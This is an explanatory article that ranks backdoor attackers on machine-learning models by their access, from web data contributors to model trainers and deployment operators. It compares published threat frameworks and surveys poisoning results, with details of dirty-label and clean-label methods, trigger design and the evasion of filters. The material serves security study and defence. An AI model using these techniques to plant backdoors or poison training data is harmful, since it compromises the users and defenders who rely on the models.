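# Ranking backdoor attackers by their access to a model, from data contributor to model trainer

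## What a backdoor is and who can touch a model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a trigger. The attacker chooses the trigger, which can be a pattern, phrase or condition, such as a sticker on a road sign or a particular comment at the top of a code file. On ordinary inputs, the model works as its owner expects. The model consists mostly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs on example inputs are close to the wanted ones. A backdoor can go unnoticed because even an expert can learn little from reading the weights about what the model will do on a new input.

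Many people handle different parts of a model before it reaches its users, so security researchers sort possible attackers into access tiers by which parts of building or running the model they can change. A tier describes an attacker's access, not their skill or whether they have a motive.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from two related attacks. With adversarial examples, the attacker alters an input to exploit mistakes that an untampered model already makes. In conventional data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attacker needs the model to keep performing well, because an owner who notices a bad model will throw it away.

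### BadNets

In 2017, training an image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors. Users without the hardware paid a cloud provider to train one, or downloaded a trained model and adapted it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked what a dishonest supplier could do in each case.

A user who outsources training chooses the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the model's layers), sends a description of it to the trainer and gets trained weights back. Because the user does not fully trust the trainer, they keep a validation set that the trainer never sees and accept the model only if its accuracy on that set reaches a chosen threshold. The easiest attack would be to add a second network that detects the trigger, but any user would spot and reject a model with extra parts, as Severi and Oprea (2021) point out in their lecture notes *Poisoning attacks*.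 Gu and colleagues therefore had to find weights that performed the user's task and detected the trigger within the user's architecture. They copied some of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, changed the copies' labels to the answers the attacker wanted, and trained on the enlarged set.

BadNets first tested the attack on handwritten digits, which a network without a backdoor read correctly 99.5% of the time. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, and the tests covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. On triggered digits, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer at most 0.09% of the time. BadNets then tested the attack on American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of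 a Post-it note. The network classified between 90% and 94% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office with a yellow Post-it stuck to it.

The attack was harder when the victim reused a pretrained model, because the victim retrained part of it on clean data. The victim kept the early layers of the backdoored American network, which detect shapes, and retrained the final ones on Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from a clean American one, but 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When the attacker strengthened the neurons that respond to the trigger before releasing the American network, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger, but it also fell to 68.3% on ordinary signs.

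### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe how well such an attack works, and nearly all the later literature reports both:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{ordinary test inputs that the model gets right}}{\text{all ordinary test inputs}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

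The attacker wants both measures to be high. In the digit experiment, the attack success rate was at least 99.91%. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, say that the triggered test set used for the second measure should leave out images that already belong to the attacker's target class. If the target class is speed-limit signs, for example, labelling a speed-limit sign correctly is no evidence of a backdoor.

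The user's validation check measures only clean accuracy because no input in the validation set contains the trigger, which is why BadNets passed it.

Both numbers are averages, which can mislead in either direction. With the bomb as trigger, overall clean accuracy on American signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, a drop a user might well dismiss, while accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Anyone who compared the two networks class by class would have had reason to be suspicious. But the user here has no untampered network to compare with, and defenders often lack such a reference model.

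The Swedish result needs a similar correction. The attacker there wanted mistakes of any kind and got them on 38.4% of triggered signs, but the honest network also made mistakes on 29.8% of signs with the same stickers. So the backdoor accounts for only about nine points in the unstrengthened version.

For a model that writes text or code, someone also has to decide which outputs count as a successful attack. Gao and colleagues describe a backdoored code-completion model that recommended an old, insecure encryption mode in contexts the attacker had picked. Successes are easy to count in that case by checking whether the mode's name appears in the output. Counting is harder when the attacker wants code that is subtly wrong.

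### From raw data to a running model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says an attacker might control part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, or the learning algorithm's code while a model is being trained. It also notes that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it, more so with generative models than with older predictive ones. Each handover adds people the next organisation has never met.

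Developers of large language models first scrape text from many public sources, so anyone with a web page may be a data contributor, meaning someone who can add some training examples but does not choose the rest. A dataset curator then decides which examples to keep and may attach the labels, which are the answers the model is to learn. Some contributors supply labels with their examples and can deliberately make them wrong, as in BadNets (dirty-label poisoning). If someone else does the labelling, a contributor can only use examples whose labels look correct to a reviewer (clean-label poisoning).

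Training code includes the loss (the formula that scores the model's errors and so determines how training changes the weights), the data loader, the architecture and the underlying libraries. The person who writes this code may never see the data or the training run. Most users of a public library don't know who maintains its dependencies, and Gao and colleagues remark that the third-party packages beneath the common frameworks are hard to audit.

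A training run executes the code on the data, using random numbers, for example to set the initial weights. A full trainer controls the data, the code, this randomness and the resulting weights, so it has the combined access of a contributor, a curator, a code author and a weight holder. A laboratory that trains and releases a model is a full trainer, and a cloud provider that trains models to order may be one too.

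A weight holder is anyone who can change the file of trained weights before the user receives it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a malicious maintainer, a compromised publishing account and an interceptor between a download mirror and the user as examples. None of them needs the original training data. The edit can be tiny. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports a backdoor that required changes to fewer than ten neurons. In the early days, nobody guarded these files very closely. Gu and colleagues looked through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public list of pretrained models, and found 22 entries without a checksum (a short code that lets a downloader confirm a file is the one its author published). One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch.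 Gu and colleagues suspected a forgotten update rather than an attack, but the episode suggests that a real substitution would have attracted little notice.

Before a model is used, engineers usually convert its weights. They may compile the model for particular hardware or quantize it, which means storing the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. They then load it on a server with its settings and instructions. A deployment operator is anyone who does any of this. This stage is easy to overlook because testing usually happens before it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for often assuming that the model being evaluated has the same configuration as the model in service. Outsiders can also interfere at this stage. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) concerns the small file that arranges a conversation into the form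 a model expects. An attacker who tampers with that file and distributes it with unmodified weights changes the model's behaviour without touching the victim's server.

The BadNets attacker was a full trainer, but the attack on digits used little of that access. It added mislabelled images to the training set and, in a few runs, retuned the training settings. Only the strengthened Swedish attack required changing weights directly. An attack can therefore be ranked by the access the attacker was assumed to have or by the access the attack used, and the two can differ by several tiers. The amount of poison also matters. Severi and Oprea call the amount in BadNets very large, since the evaluation starts at a tenth of the training set. That much is easy for a full trainer to add but mostly out of reach for a stranger with a web page.

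### What the order is for

A defender uses the ranking to decide whom to distrust, and therefore what to inspect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats the stages of a model's life as security boundaries as well as steps in time. The boundaries are the useful part, because at each one somebody accepts something that somebody else made.

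Guo and colleagues compare two cases. If the attacker only contributes data, an honest trainer can search the training set for poisoned examples before the model reaches the user. Wrong labels are then a risk for the attacker, because a reviewer can spot them. If the attacker is the trainer, nobody honest sees the training set. The user can examine only the finished model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes its weights. A full trainer can therefore use poisoned images that would give a contributor away.

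The same reasoning extends to the other roles:

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | What honest parties can still inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data contributor | Some training examples, sometimes with their labels | The training set, the code, the run, the weights |
| Dataset curator | Which examples enter, and their labels | The raw data against the final selection, the code, the run, the weights |
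| Training-code author | Loss, data loader, architecture, libraries | The source code, the data, the weights |
| Full trainer | Data, code, randomness and weights | The finished model |
| Weight holder | The finished weights | The file against the trainer's original, if the trainer is honest and kept one |
| Deployment operator | The converted model, its settings, the server | The original weights, a fresh conversion of them, the outputs |

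The table follows the order of manufacture, with the full trainer at the training run. That is not yet an order of power, and whether each tier contains the one below it needs a test of its own. For any single tier, a defender should ask:

- What can its holder make the model do?
- What can a defender still detect?
- How hard is the access to get?

A single score cannot capture all three answers. The trainer in BadNets could make the model misread any digit as any other and still pass the user's check, but only after someone hired that trainer. Publishing a poisoned web page costs almost nothing, but the page may never enter a training set. Gao and colleagues rate an attack through a shared code library as requiring the fewest assumptions about the attacker, who sees neither the data nor the architecture, but also as the attack that could reach the most victims.

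### An example company

Suppose a software company wants a coding assistant for its staff. It downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and modify. The company fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on its own code and a public collection of programming questions and answers written by strangers. It then quantizes the result to fit on its own servers, and staff use the assistant from their editors.

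This company is ordinary. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models' share of traffic at one large AI gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. He also quotes an analyst who summarizes the usual process in business as "evaluate, fine-tune, quantize, deploy". The company's worry is also current. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

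Every role appears in this example, and several appear twice. The model's developer was a full trainer, and it used data from contributors and curators whom the company cannot name. Whoever controls the download page is a weight holder. In fine-tuning, the strangers who wrote the public questions and answers are data contributors, whoever assembled the collection is a curator, and the company itself is the full trainer, relying on libraries that other people wrote. The engineers who quantize and serve the model are deployment operators, and the people who wrote the conversion tool partly fill that role too.

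The two rounds differ just as much in what the company can inspect. It can read every example it fine-tunes on, but it has almost nothing to read from the first round. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) adds that people who download public models typically have no original weights to compare theirs with. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that a safer file format stops a weights file from running malicious code when someone opens it, but does nothing about a model whose weights make it behave maliciously.

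Fine-tuning may remove a backdoor from the model the company inherited, but the company cannot count on it. Severi and Oprea thought that a BadNets backdoor would most likely not survive if the user retrained all the layers, but NIST cites later attacks whose backdoors persisted through fine-tuning and even through additional safety training.

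## Choosing a ranking: how published frameworks order attackers

The company with the coding assistant can start from existing work. Researchers have published several rankings since 2020, and NIST has a list of attacker capabilities that could be developed into one. These schemes disagree, mostly because they measure different things, and some put the same attack at opposite ends.

### Control over training

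Guo and colleagues use only two tiers. An attacker who trains the model has full control, and one who only contributes data has partial control.

They then split partial control into dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. A clean-label attacker has to poison images that already belong to the target class, because only those will receive the label the attacker wants.

Guo and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on the inputs to the finished model, the model itself, or the training set. A defender can act on the training set only when the attacker has partial rather than full control of training.

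Guo and colleagues mention attackers who change the weights or the architecture directly, but leave them out of the scheme as inflexible and of limited interest. That 2021 judgement looks dated given the tiny edit that Microsoft reported. The scheme also has no tier for someone who writes the loss but never sees the data. It counts changing the loss among the powers of full control, but this person has none of the others.

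Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, use three scenarios that differ in what the victim accepts from a third party. For each scenario, they describe what each side controls, including the training schedule (how the training run is set up) and the inference pipeline (how the deployed system processes an input).

| The victim adopts a third party's | Attacker controls | Defender controls |
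| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | Training set | Training set, training schedule, model, inference pipeline |
| Training platform | Training set, training schedule | Model, inference pipeline |
| Trained model | Training set, training schedule, model | Inference pipeline, and the model if its files are available |

The attacker has more control, and the defender less, in each successive row. Li, Jiang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for one scenario can also occur in later ones, and that defences designed for one scenario also work in earlier ones. The conclusion about attacks assumes that each attacker can do everything the previous one could.

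The table lists the platform as having no control over the model, which is odd because the platform produces the weights. Li, Jiang and colleagues use "model" to mean the model's structure, and they say the platform does not control it because the user would notice a change. But a platform could still change the structure and risk being noticed. So the table mixes two criteria, whether an attacker can change something and whether the change would go undetected.

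Papers still use these scenarios. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) uses the platform and trained-model scenarios. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses the dataset scenario, and its attacker can rewrite all the training data but knows nothing about the architecture or the loss. The partial-control attacker in Guo and colleagues' scheme may know both but only adds examples. A loose comparison would class both as "data" attackers, even though the first has more control and the second has more knowledge, so a defence that stops one might fail against the other.

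### Points of entry

Gao and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker gets in. They name six of these attack surfaces and give each a rough rating for attack success rate:

- Outsourcing (very high): the victim hires a dishonest training provider.
- Code poisoning (high): the attacker alters a library that the victim uses for training.
- Collaborative learning (high): the attacker is one of many participants who train a shared model on their own data and send in updates.
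- Data collection (medium): the attacker gets poisoned examples into the victim's training set.
- Pretrained models (medium): the victim adapts a model that the attacker has released.
- Post-deployment (medium): an intruder changes the weights of a model already in use, for example by flipping bits in the memory of a shared server.

Success does not rise steadily with access in this list. Gao and colleagues rate the success of post-deployment attackers, who have white-box access and so can see inside the model, as medium, but rate that of code poisoners, who have black-box access, as high. The exact ratings are only a rough guide, because they summarise separate experiments on different models and Gao and colleagues found few studies of either type of attack. One early attempt to plant a backdoor by changing weights after deployment had a success rate of only 50%.

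The list is broader than the schemes based on control, and it includes attackers who tamper with a model after deployment. Gao and colleagues point out that such an attack bypasses every offline check of the data or the model because it happens after those checks, but that the attacker must first break into the system.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes data contributors in more detail. A passive outsider leaves corrupted data on the web and waits for a scraper to collect it. An active outsider can send samples directly to whoever is gathering them, such as the operator of a spam filter or a chatbot. The paper also separates attacks that work on any model from attacks tailored to a particular one. It includes little about training code or deployment, which is reasonable in a survey of datasets.

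The frameworks' most useful distinction for a ranking is between attacks that need access only during training and attacks that also need access to later inputs. Backdoor attacks need both, because someone has to put the trigger in an input. NIST calls them the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Most rankings assume the attacker has access to later inputs. But someone who tampers with the weights of a bank's internal model may never get to send it an input, and would then have to choose a trigger that ordinary users will type anyway.

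Goldblum and colleagues also give an example that is hard to place in any single ranking. A participant in collaborative learning is a very strong attacker because they completely control their own data, labels and updates, but a weak one because they hold only a small slice of the training data.

### Capabilities without an order

NIST's 2025 guide (AI 100-2 E2025) lists attackers' capabilities but does not rank attackers. For predictive AI, such as classifiers, it lists six capabilities: control of training data, model parameters, test inputs and source code, plus query access and "label limit". Label limit is a restriction rather than a capability, since it marks attackers limited to clean-label poisoning. Source code control includes control of third-party libraries and the random number generator.

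NIST's scheme classifies an attacker's knowledge separately from their control. For instance, an attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the model but not the training data. This separation avoids much of the confusion in the other schemes.

NIST's list for generative AI has only four entries: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and control of resources that the model reads while in use, such as web pages. It omits control of source code, so a reader who used only this list would overlook the people who write training libraries. NIST does warn elsewhere in the guide that AI inherits the risks of third-party software.

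*Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises the guide as hard to use because model poisoning has three different identifiers, depending on the type of system and the attacker's aim. It also adds code injection, an attack the guide does not cover.

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also decline to rank attackers. "Rather than a single linear ordering", they use several independent dimensions, including the stage at which the backdoor enters, the type of trigger and the treatment of labels. Their stages are data, parameters and inference, so an attacker who writes training code has no obvious place here either.

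### White-box and black-box

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, places attackers on a scale from white-box to black-box, with everything in between called grey-box. A white-box attacker has full access to the data, the training and the model, like someone who trains a backdoored model and releases it. A black-box attacker can influence the model only indirectly, for example by putting stickers on real stop signs and hoping that photographs of them end up in a training set.

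These terms are hard to use for ranking attackers because Abad and colleagues define them for the attacker and the defender together. Both have full access in the white-box case and very little in the black-box case. In the scheme of Li, Jiang and colleagues, the defender's control shrinks as the attacker's grows. Arguably the worst case for a defender is an attacker who controls all of the training and lets customers send inputs and see outputs but never hands over the weights. On the scale in *SoK*, that attacker is grey-box, and so is a contributor who poisons a few examples in somebody else's training set.

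Other papers use the same words differently. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) classifies only the attacker, and calls data poisoning grey-box and code poisoning black-box. It also counts as black-box an attack in which malware rewrites the weights of a running model in memory, because the attacker can work out the architecture from a snapshot of the victim's system. Gao and colleagues call the same attack white-box. NIST uses the terms to describe what the attacker knows, while Guo and colleagues use them to describe what the defender can examine. Readers can therefore learn very little from the term "black-box attack" without checking the paper's definition.

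### The schemes side by side

The table matches each role to its nearest category in the six main schemes. A dash means the scheme has no matching category.

| Role | Guo and colleagues | Li, Jiang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Goldblum and colleagues | NIST | Abad and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data contributor | Partial control, with or without labels | Third-party dataset | Data collection | Passive or active outsider | Training data control, sometimes with label limit | Black-box if indirect, otherwise grey-box |
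| Dataset curator | Partial control, with labels | Third-party dataset | Data collection | — | Training data control | Grey-box |
| Training-code author | — | — | Code poisoning | — | Source code control (predictive AI only) | Grey-box |
| Full trainer | Full control | Third-party platform or model | Outsourcing, or pretrained if released | Mentioned in passing | Data, code and model control combined | White-box |
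| Weight holder | Mentioned, then set aside | Third-party model | Pretrained | Attack on a pretrained model | Model control | Grey-box |
| Deployment operator | — | — | Post-deployment, in part | — | — | Grey-box |

The frameworks cover the deployment operator least well. Even Gao and colleagues have in mind an intruder who tampers with a running model, rather than an engineer who quantizes it or writes its configuration. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. The frameworks also tend to group curators with contributors, although choosing the whole training set is very different from adding a page to it.

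### The dispute over code poisoning

Published frameworks disagree most about where to rank the training-code author. Gao and colleagues put this attacker at the bottom because code poisoning requires the fewest assumptions. Other schemes put the same attacker near the top. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) orders capabilities from weak to strong as read, inject, modify and logically corrupt. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls logic corruption, meaning interference with the learning algorithm, the most advanced attack on training.

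Gao and colleagues' main example of code poisoning is the "blind" backdoor, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) classify differently in *BackdoorBench*. They divide attackers into those who can only manipulate the training data and those who also control the training process, and they place the blind backdoor in the second group. It is called blind because the attacker never sees the victim's data, the training run or the finished model.

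Gao and colleagues rank attackers by the access they need beforehand, whereas rankings by control use the power attackers gain. The blind attacker needs to see almost nothing, but once the victim runs the poisoned code, that code handles every training example and can make copies with the trigger added. This gives the attacker much of the power of a full trainer.

Gao and colleagues' placement of the code author is questionable even as a ranking of access. They compare attackers by their access to the architecture, the parameters and the training data, but not to the code, which is the one thing a code author must be able to change. The code author ranks lowest partly because of this omission. Getting a malicious change into a popular library could well be harder than publishing a web page. Li, Ma and colleagues think it is realistic, because large training libraries often lack tests that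 would catch a backdoor that leaves normal training intact. But a stranger's change usually has to get past a human maintainer too.

Wu and colleagues' category does not fit the blind attacker perfectly either, because that attacker can change code but not the victim's stored dataset. A data contributor can change only the data.

The access an attack requires helps a defender estimate how many people could attempt it, and the power an attacker gains helps estimate the damage if one of them succeeds. The ranking should include both access and power, in separate columns.

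The frameworks also disagree about BadNets. Li, Ma and colleagues classify it as white-box, the strongest setting, because they assume the attacker has full access to the model and the training set. Wu and colleagues classify it as data poisoning, their weaker category, which fits the attack on digits because that attack mostly poisoned the training data.

### Which scheme to use

The three scenarios of Li, Jiang and colleagues are a good starting point for comparing papers because authors already state their assumptions in those terms. The comparison should also record whether the attacker sets the labels, as Guo and colleagues do, and what the attacker knows, as NIST does. Control over labels matters especially because tests against dirty-label attacks are weak evidence about a contributor who cannot choose labels. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that the vast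 majority tested only against dirty-label attacks.

For auditing a supplier, NIST's list works better than any ranking, because the auditor mainly needs to know what each supplier can change. The predictive-AI version suits the company better, even though its assistant is a language model, because that version includes source code. The developer of the downloaded model would then control data, code and parameters, while the maintainer of a training library would control only code. NIST's list lacks conversion tools and server settings, so the auditor would need to add an entry for them.

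Guo and colleagues' split is the most practical for planning defences, because it separates cases where somebody honest can inspect the training set from cases where nobody can. The company faces both, since it can inspect its own fine-tuning data but not the data used to train the model it downloaded. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of published defences act after training and fewer than 5% act before it, so the company will find the least research on the stage where it can see the most.

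## Rating a data contributor: control of labels

A contributor who sets the labels on their own examples can plant a backdoor with nearly any trigger while knowing almost nothing about the victim's model. Without this control, a contributor usually has to know more, supply more examples, or accept a trigger that an algorithm picks.

Many contributors are weaker attackers because they don't control how their data is labeled. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that developers of malware detectors often take their labels from third-party antivirus software, so the person who submits a file doesn't decide whether it is labeled as malware. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) looks at active learning, in which a partly trained model selects the examples it would learn most from and human annotators label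 them.

### How a wrong label teaches the trigger

A dirty-label attacker might add a trigger to a picture of a frog and label it "bird". Since the frog doesn't help the model predict that label, the model relies on the trigger, which appears on every poisoned picture and always goes with the same label. The model therefore learns a shortcut from the trigger to "bird".

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, work out the size of this effect for a very simple text classifier, one that gives each phrase a weight and adds the weights up. Suppose an example contains the trigger phrase $x_T$ times and has the label "positive". One step of training then raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

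$$x_T\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "positive" that the model already gives the example. If the trigger occurs once in a glowing review that the model rates 99% likely to be positive, the push is 0.01. If it occurs once in a scathing review that the model rates 1% likely to be positive, and the attacker has labelled that review "positive" anyway, the push is 0.99. The wrong label teaches the trigger 99 times as fast.

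Deep networks are more complicated than this, but they show the same pattern. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested the BadNets attack with wrong and with correct labels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With 25 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 88.12% when the labels were wrong and 2.60% when they were correct. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found that about 75 mislabelled images were more than enough, but even when they put the trigger on 1,250 correctly labelled images, a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one class out of ten.

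Wrong labels don't guarantee that a backdoor attack succeeds. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 50 of the 100,000 images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and the success rate of the BadNets attack stayed below 0.5% with either wrong or correct labels.

Nothing in a mislabelled picture except the trigger supports its label, so a model learns the trigger well, but the wrong label is also easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 images they trusted, then used it to score a full training set containing 100 poisoned images. Of the 300 images whose labels the classifier rated least likely, about 20 were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A reviewer who sees several mislabelled animals with the same pattern in the corner has found both the poisoned images and the trigger.

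In these attacks, information about the trigger enters the model through the labels. This has another drawback for the attacker, because *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that a defender with enough labelled samples of the hidden behaviour could learn it too.

### Making correct labels work

A clean-label attacker controls only the inputs. The formula suggests that one approach is to find or make correctly labeled examples that the model would otherwise misclassify.

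Turner and colleagues altered pictures from the target class to make them hard for a network to recognise, but not for a person, and then added the trigger. One version used a generative model to shift each picture slightly towards another class. The other worked better, and used a separately trained classifier to find small changes that would make that classifier misclassify the picture. With 75 of these images, the second version passed 50% success on half of the classes. Without the alterations, the attack needed at least 300 images to have a useful effect.

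The training record supports the explanation. The victim's model came to label the poisoned pictures correctly, but it kept mislabeling them when Turner and colleagues removed the trigger, so it must have been relying on the trigger. Adding a little random noise to the pictures made the attack stronger, but adding a lot made it weaker. Turner and colleagues think that a model trained on featureless pictures learns to use the trigger only when a picture has no other useful features, whereas the attacker needs the trigger to override the features of a clearly visible frog.

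Shafahi and colleagues took a different approach, called feature collision. The early layers of a network turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer classifies the picture from that list. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features. The attacker starts from a base picture $b$, such as a dog, and a picture $t$ that the model should later get wrong, such as a particular fish. They then search for a poisoned picture

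$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

where $f$ gives the features. The first term moves the picture's features towards those of the fish, the second keeps it looking like the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance. A reviewer labels the result "dog", and is right to. But the victim's model learns that features like these mean "dog", so it calls the fish a dog as well.

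One such poisoned picture was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials when the victim reused a known network and retrained only its last layer. The test favored the attack because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, so the model could fit all of them, including the poisoned one. This is not yet a backdoor, because the attack changes the answer for a single chosen picture and has no trigger.

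The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) keeps the trigger out of the training data. It uses poisoned pictures that look like the target class but have features resembling those of another class with the trigger added. In tests on pairs of classes, with 100 poisoned pictures added to 800 clean ones in the target class, accuracy on triggered pictures fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, which in a two-class task means an attack success rate of about 56%. The BadNets method, with wrong labels and a visible trigger, lowered accuracy to 42.4%, so using correct labels barely weakened the attack here. Saha and colleagues also tried a statistical filter that discards suspicious training pictures. In eight of the ten pairs, it removed 135 clean pictures and none of the poisoned ones.

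### What the attacker needs instead

The near-tie depended on the attacker knowing the victim's features. Saha's attacker had the same pretrained network as the victim, who left most of it unchanged. In a variant that used features from an earlier layer, the attack weakened when the victim retrained three layers instead of one, with accuracy on triggered pictures rising from 50.4% to 64.6%. Against a classifier with 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisoned pictures.

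Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poisoned picture stopped working when the victim retrained every layer, because the early layers learned to tell the poisoned dog from the fish. They needed about 50 pictures, each with a faint overlay of the target picture, to succeed about 60% of the time. A wrong guess about the victim's network also weakens the attack, because different networks produce different features (*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, 2019). In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), Souri, Fowl and colleagues were the first to make a hidden-trigger attack work on networks trained from scratch, partly by retraining their own model while they made the poison.

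An attacker can use a stand-in model of this kind instead of knowing the real one. Turner and colleagues built their altered pictures with a different type of network trained on a different dataset, and the attack was weaker but still worked. The attacker in Zeng and colleagues' work needs even less, only some examples of the target class and some public pictures of the same general kind. The attacker trains a stand-in on these and computes a faint pattern, used as the trigger, that makes the stand-in more confident that a picture belongs to the target class. With 25 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the attack reached 97.36%, better than BadNets had done with wrong labels. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it reached 99.89% with three images.

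An attacker who cannot change labels also cannot choose the trigger freely. BadNets worked with several unrelated stickers because the changed labels trained the model to associate each one with the target class. Zeng and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier clean-label attacks to their use of arbitrary triggers, which have no connection with the target class.

An attacker with none of this knowledge can try poisoning more pictures, but they all have to be in the target class, so a small share of the dataset can be a large share of that class. Zeng and colleagues found that an ordinary trigger with correct labels needed about 70% of the target class on CIFAR-10. Poisoning on that scale starts to lower accuracy on clean pictures from the class, which a defender can notice by comparing classes. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole class, the model failed on every picture in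 it that lacked the trigger.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

For small image classifiers, attackers who can't change labels now succeed nearly as often as those who can. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses no stand-in model. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and the paper derives the fixed pattern that should stand out most against them. Adding this pattern to twenty correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training images gave a success rate of 95.72%, and adding it to a single image gave 74.41%. Models trained on clean data responded to the pattern at most 5.2% of the time, so the poisoned models had learned it.

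That attack seems to require less access and no extra knowledge, though the attacker in these tests could choose from all the training images of the target class and replace some with altered copies, which a stranger with a web page can't do. On larger photographs in 100 classes, the attack took 520 images to reach 83.76%, which was 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class. Results also varied with the victim's architecture. On a small vision transformer, a relative of the networks behind language models, the attack reached 35.77% with 20 images and 53.58% with 100.

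In the same paper, *Narcissus* scored 0.53%, compared with 97.36% in its original tests. Yang and colleagues allowed the attack slightly fewer images and a fainter pattern, and did not strengthen the trigger at test time, which Zeng and colleagues had done. A clean-label success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the limits placed on the attacker.

In text classification the gap is still wide, but an attacker who knows the training data can narrow it. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, poisoned 2% of the training set but kept the labels correct. When they chose the texts at random, the average success rate over 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger was 42.2%. When they chose texts for which a stand-in model gave the correct class the lowest probability, the average rose to 67.7%.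 The attacker must be able to read the whole training set to do this, and the result depends on the stand-in. On film reviews, one kind of trigger succeeded 90.3% of the time against the language model RoBERTa when the stand-in was a similar model, BERT, but 5.0% of the time when it was an older type of network.

In general, clean-label backdoors are still weaker than dirty-label ones but stealthier, as *HalluProbe* (November 2026) described them. An attacker who can set labels may still want that stealth. When *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tried wrong labels in a clean-label attack whose attacker also has access to training, the attack succeeded more often but survived defences less well.

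### When the writer supplies the label

A language model learns from text, and whether a contributor controls the labels depends on the stage of training.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in huge amounts of text, so the label at every point is the word the writer put there. Anyone whose web page enters the training set has therefore written both the input and the label, and nobody could relabel the page without rewriting it. This removes the distinction between dirty-label and clean-label contributors at this stage. A filter may still throw out a page that reads oddly, but the writer fully controls what follows the trigger.

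Instruction tuning comes later and uses pairs of prompts and responses. The response is the label, and by default the contributor writes both. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) assumes that a third party supplies 3% of the pairs and can mislabel them. Wan and colleagues inserted mislabelled examples that mentioned James Bond into five training datasets. The model then classified negative texts that mentioned him as positive nearly 100% of the time, averaged over thirteen tasks that they had not poisoned.

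The developer can separate control of the labels from control of the inputs by having someone else write the responses. A company with a coding assistant, for example, could keep the questions strangers submit and have its own engineers answer them. Wan and colleagues designed their clean-label attack to work despite this defense. It uses barely positive texts that a stand-in model classifies as negative. Because the texts are in fact positive, an honest annotator would give them the label the attacker wants.

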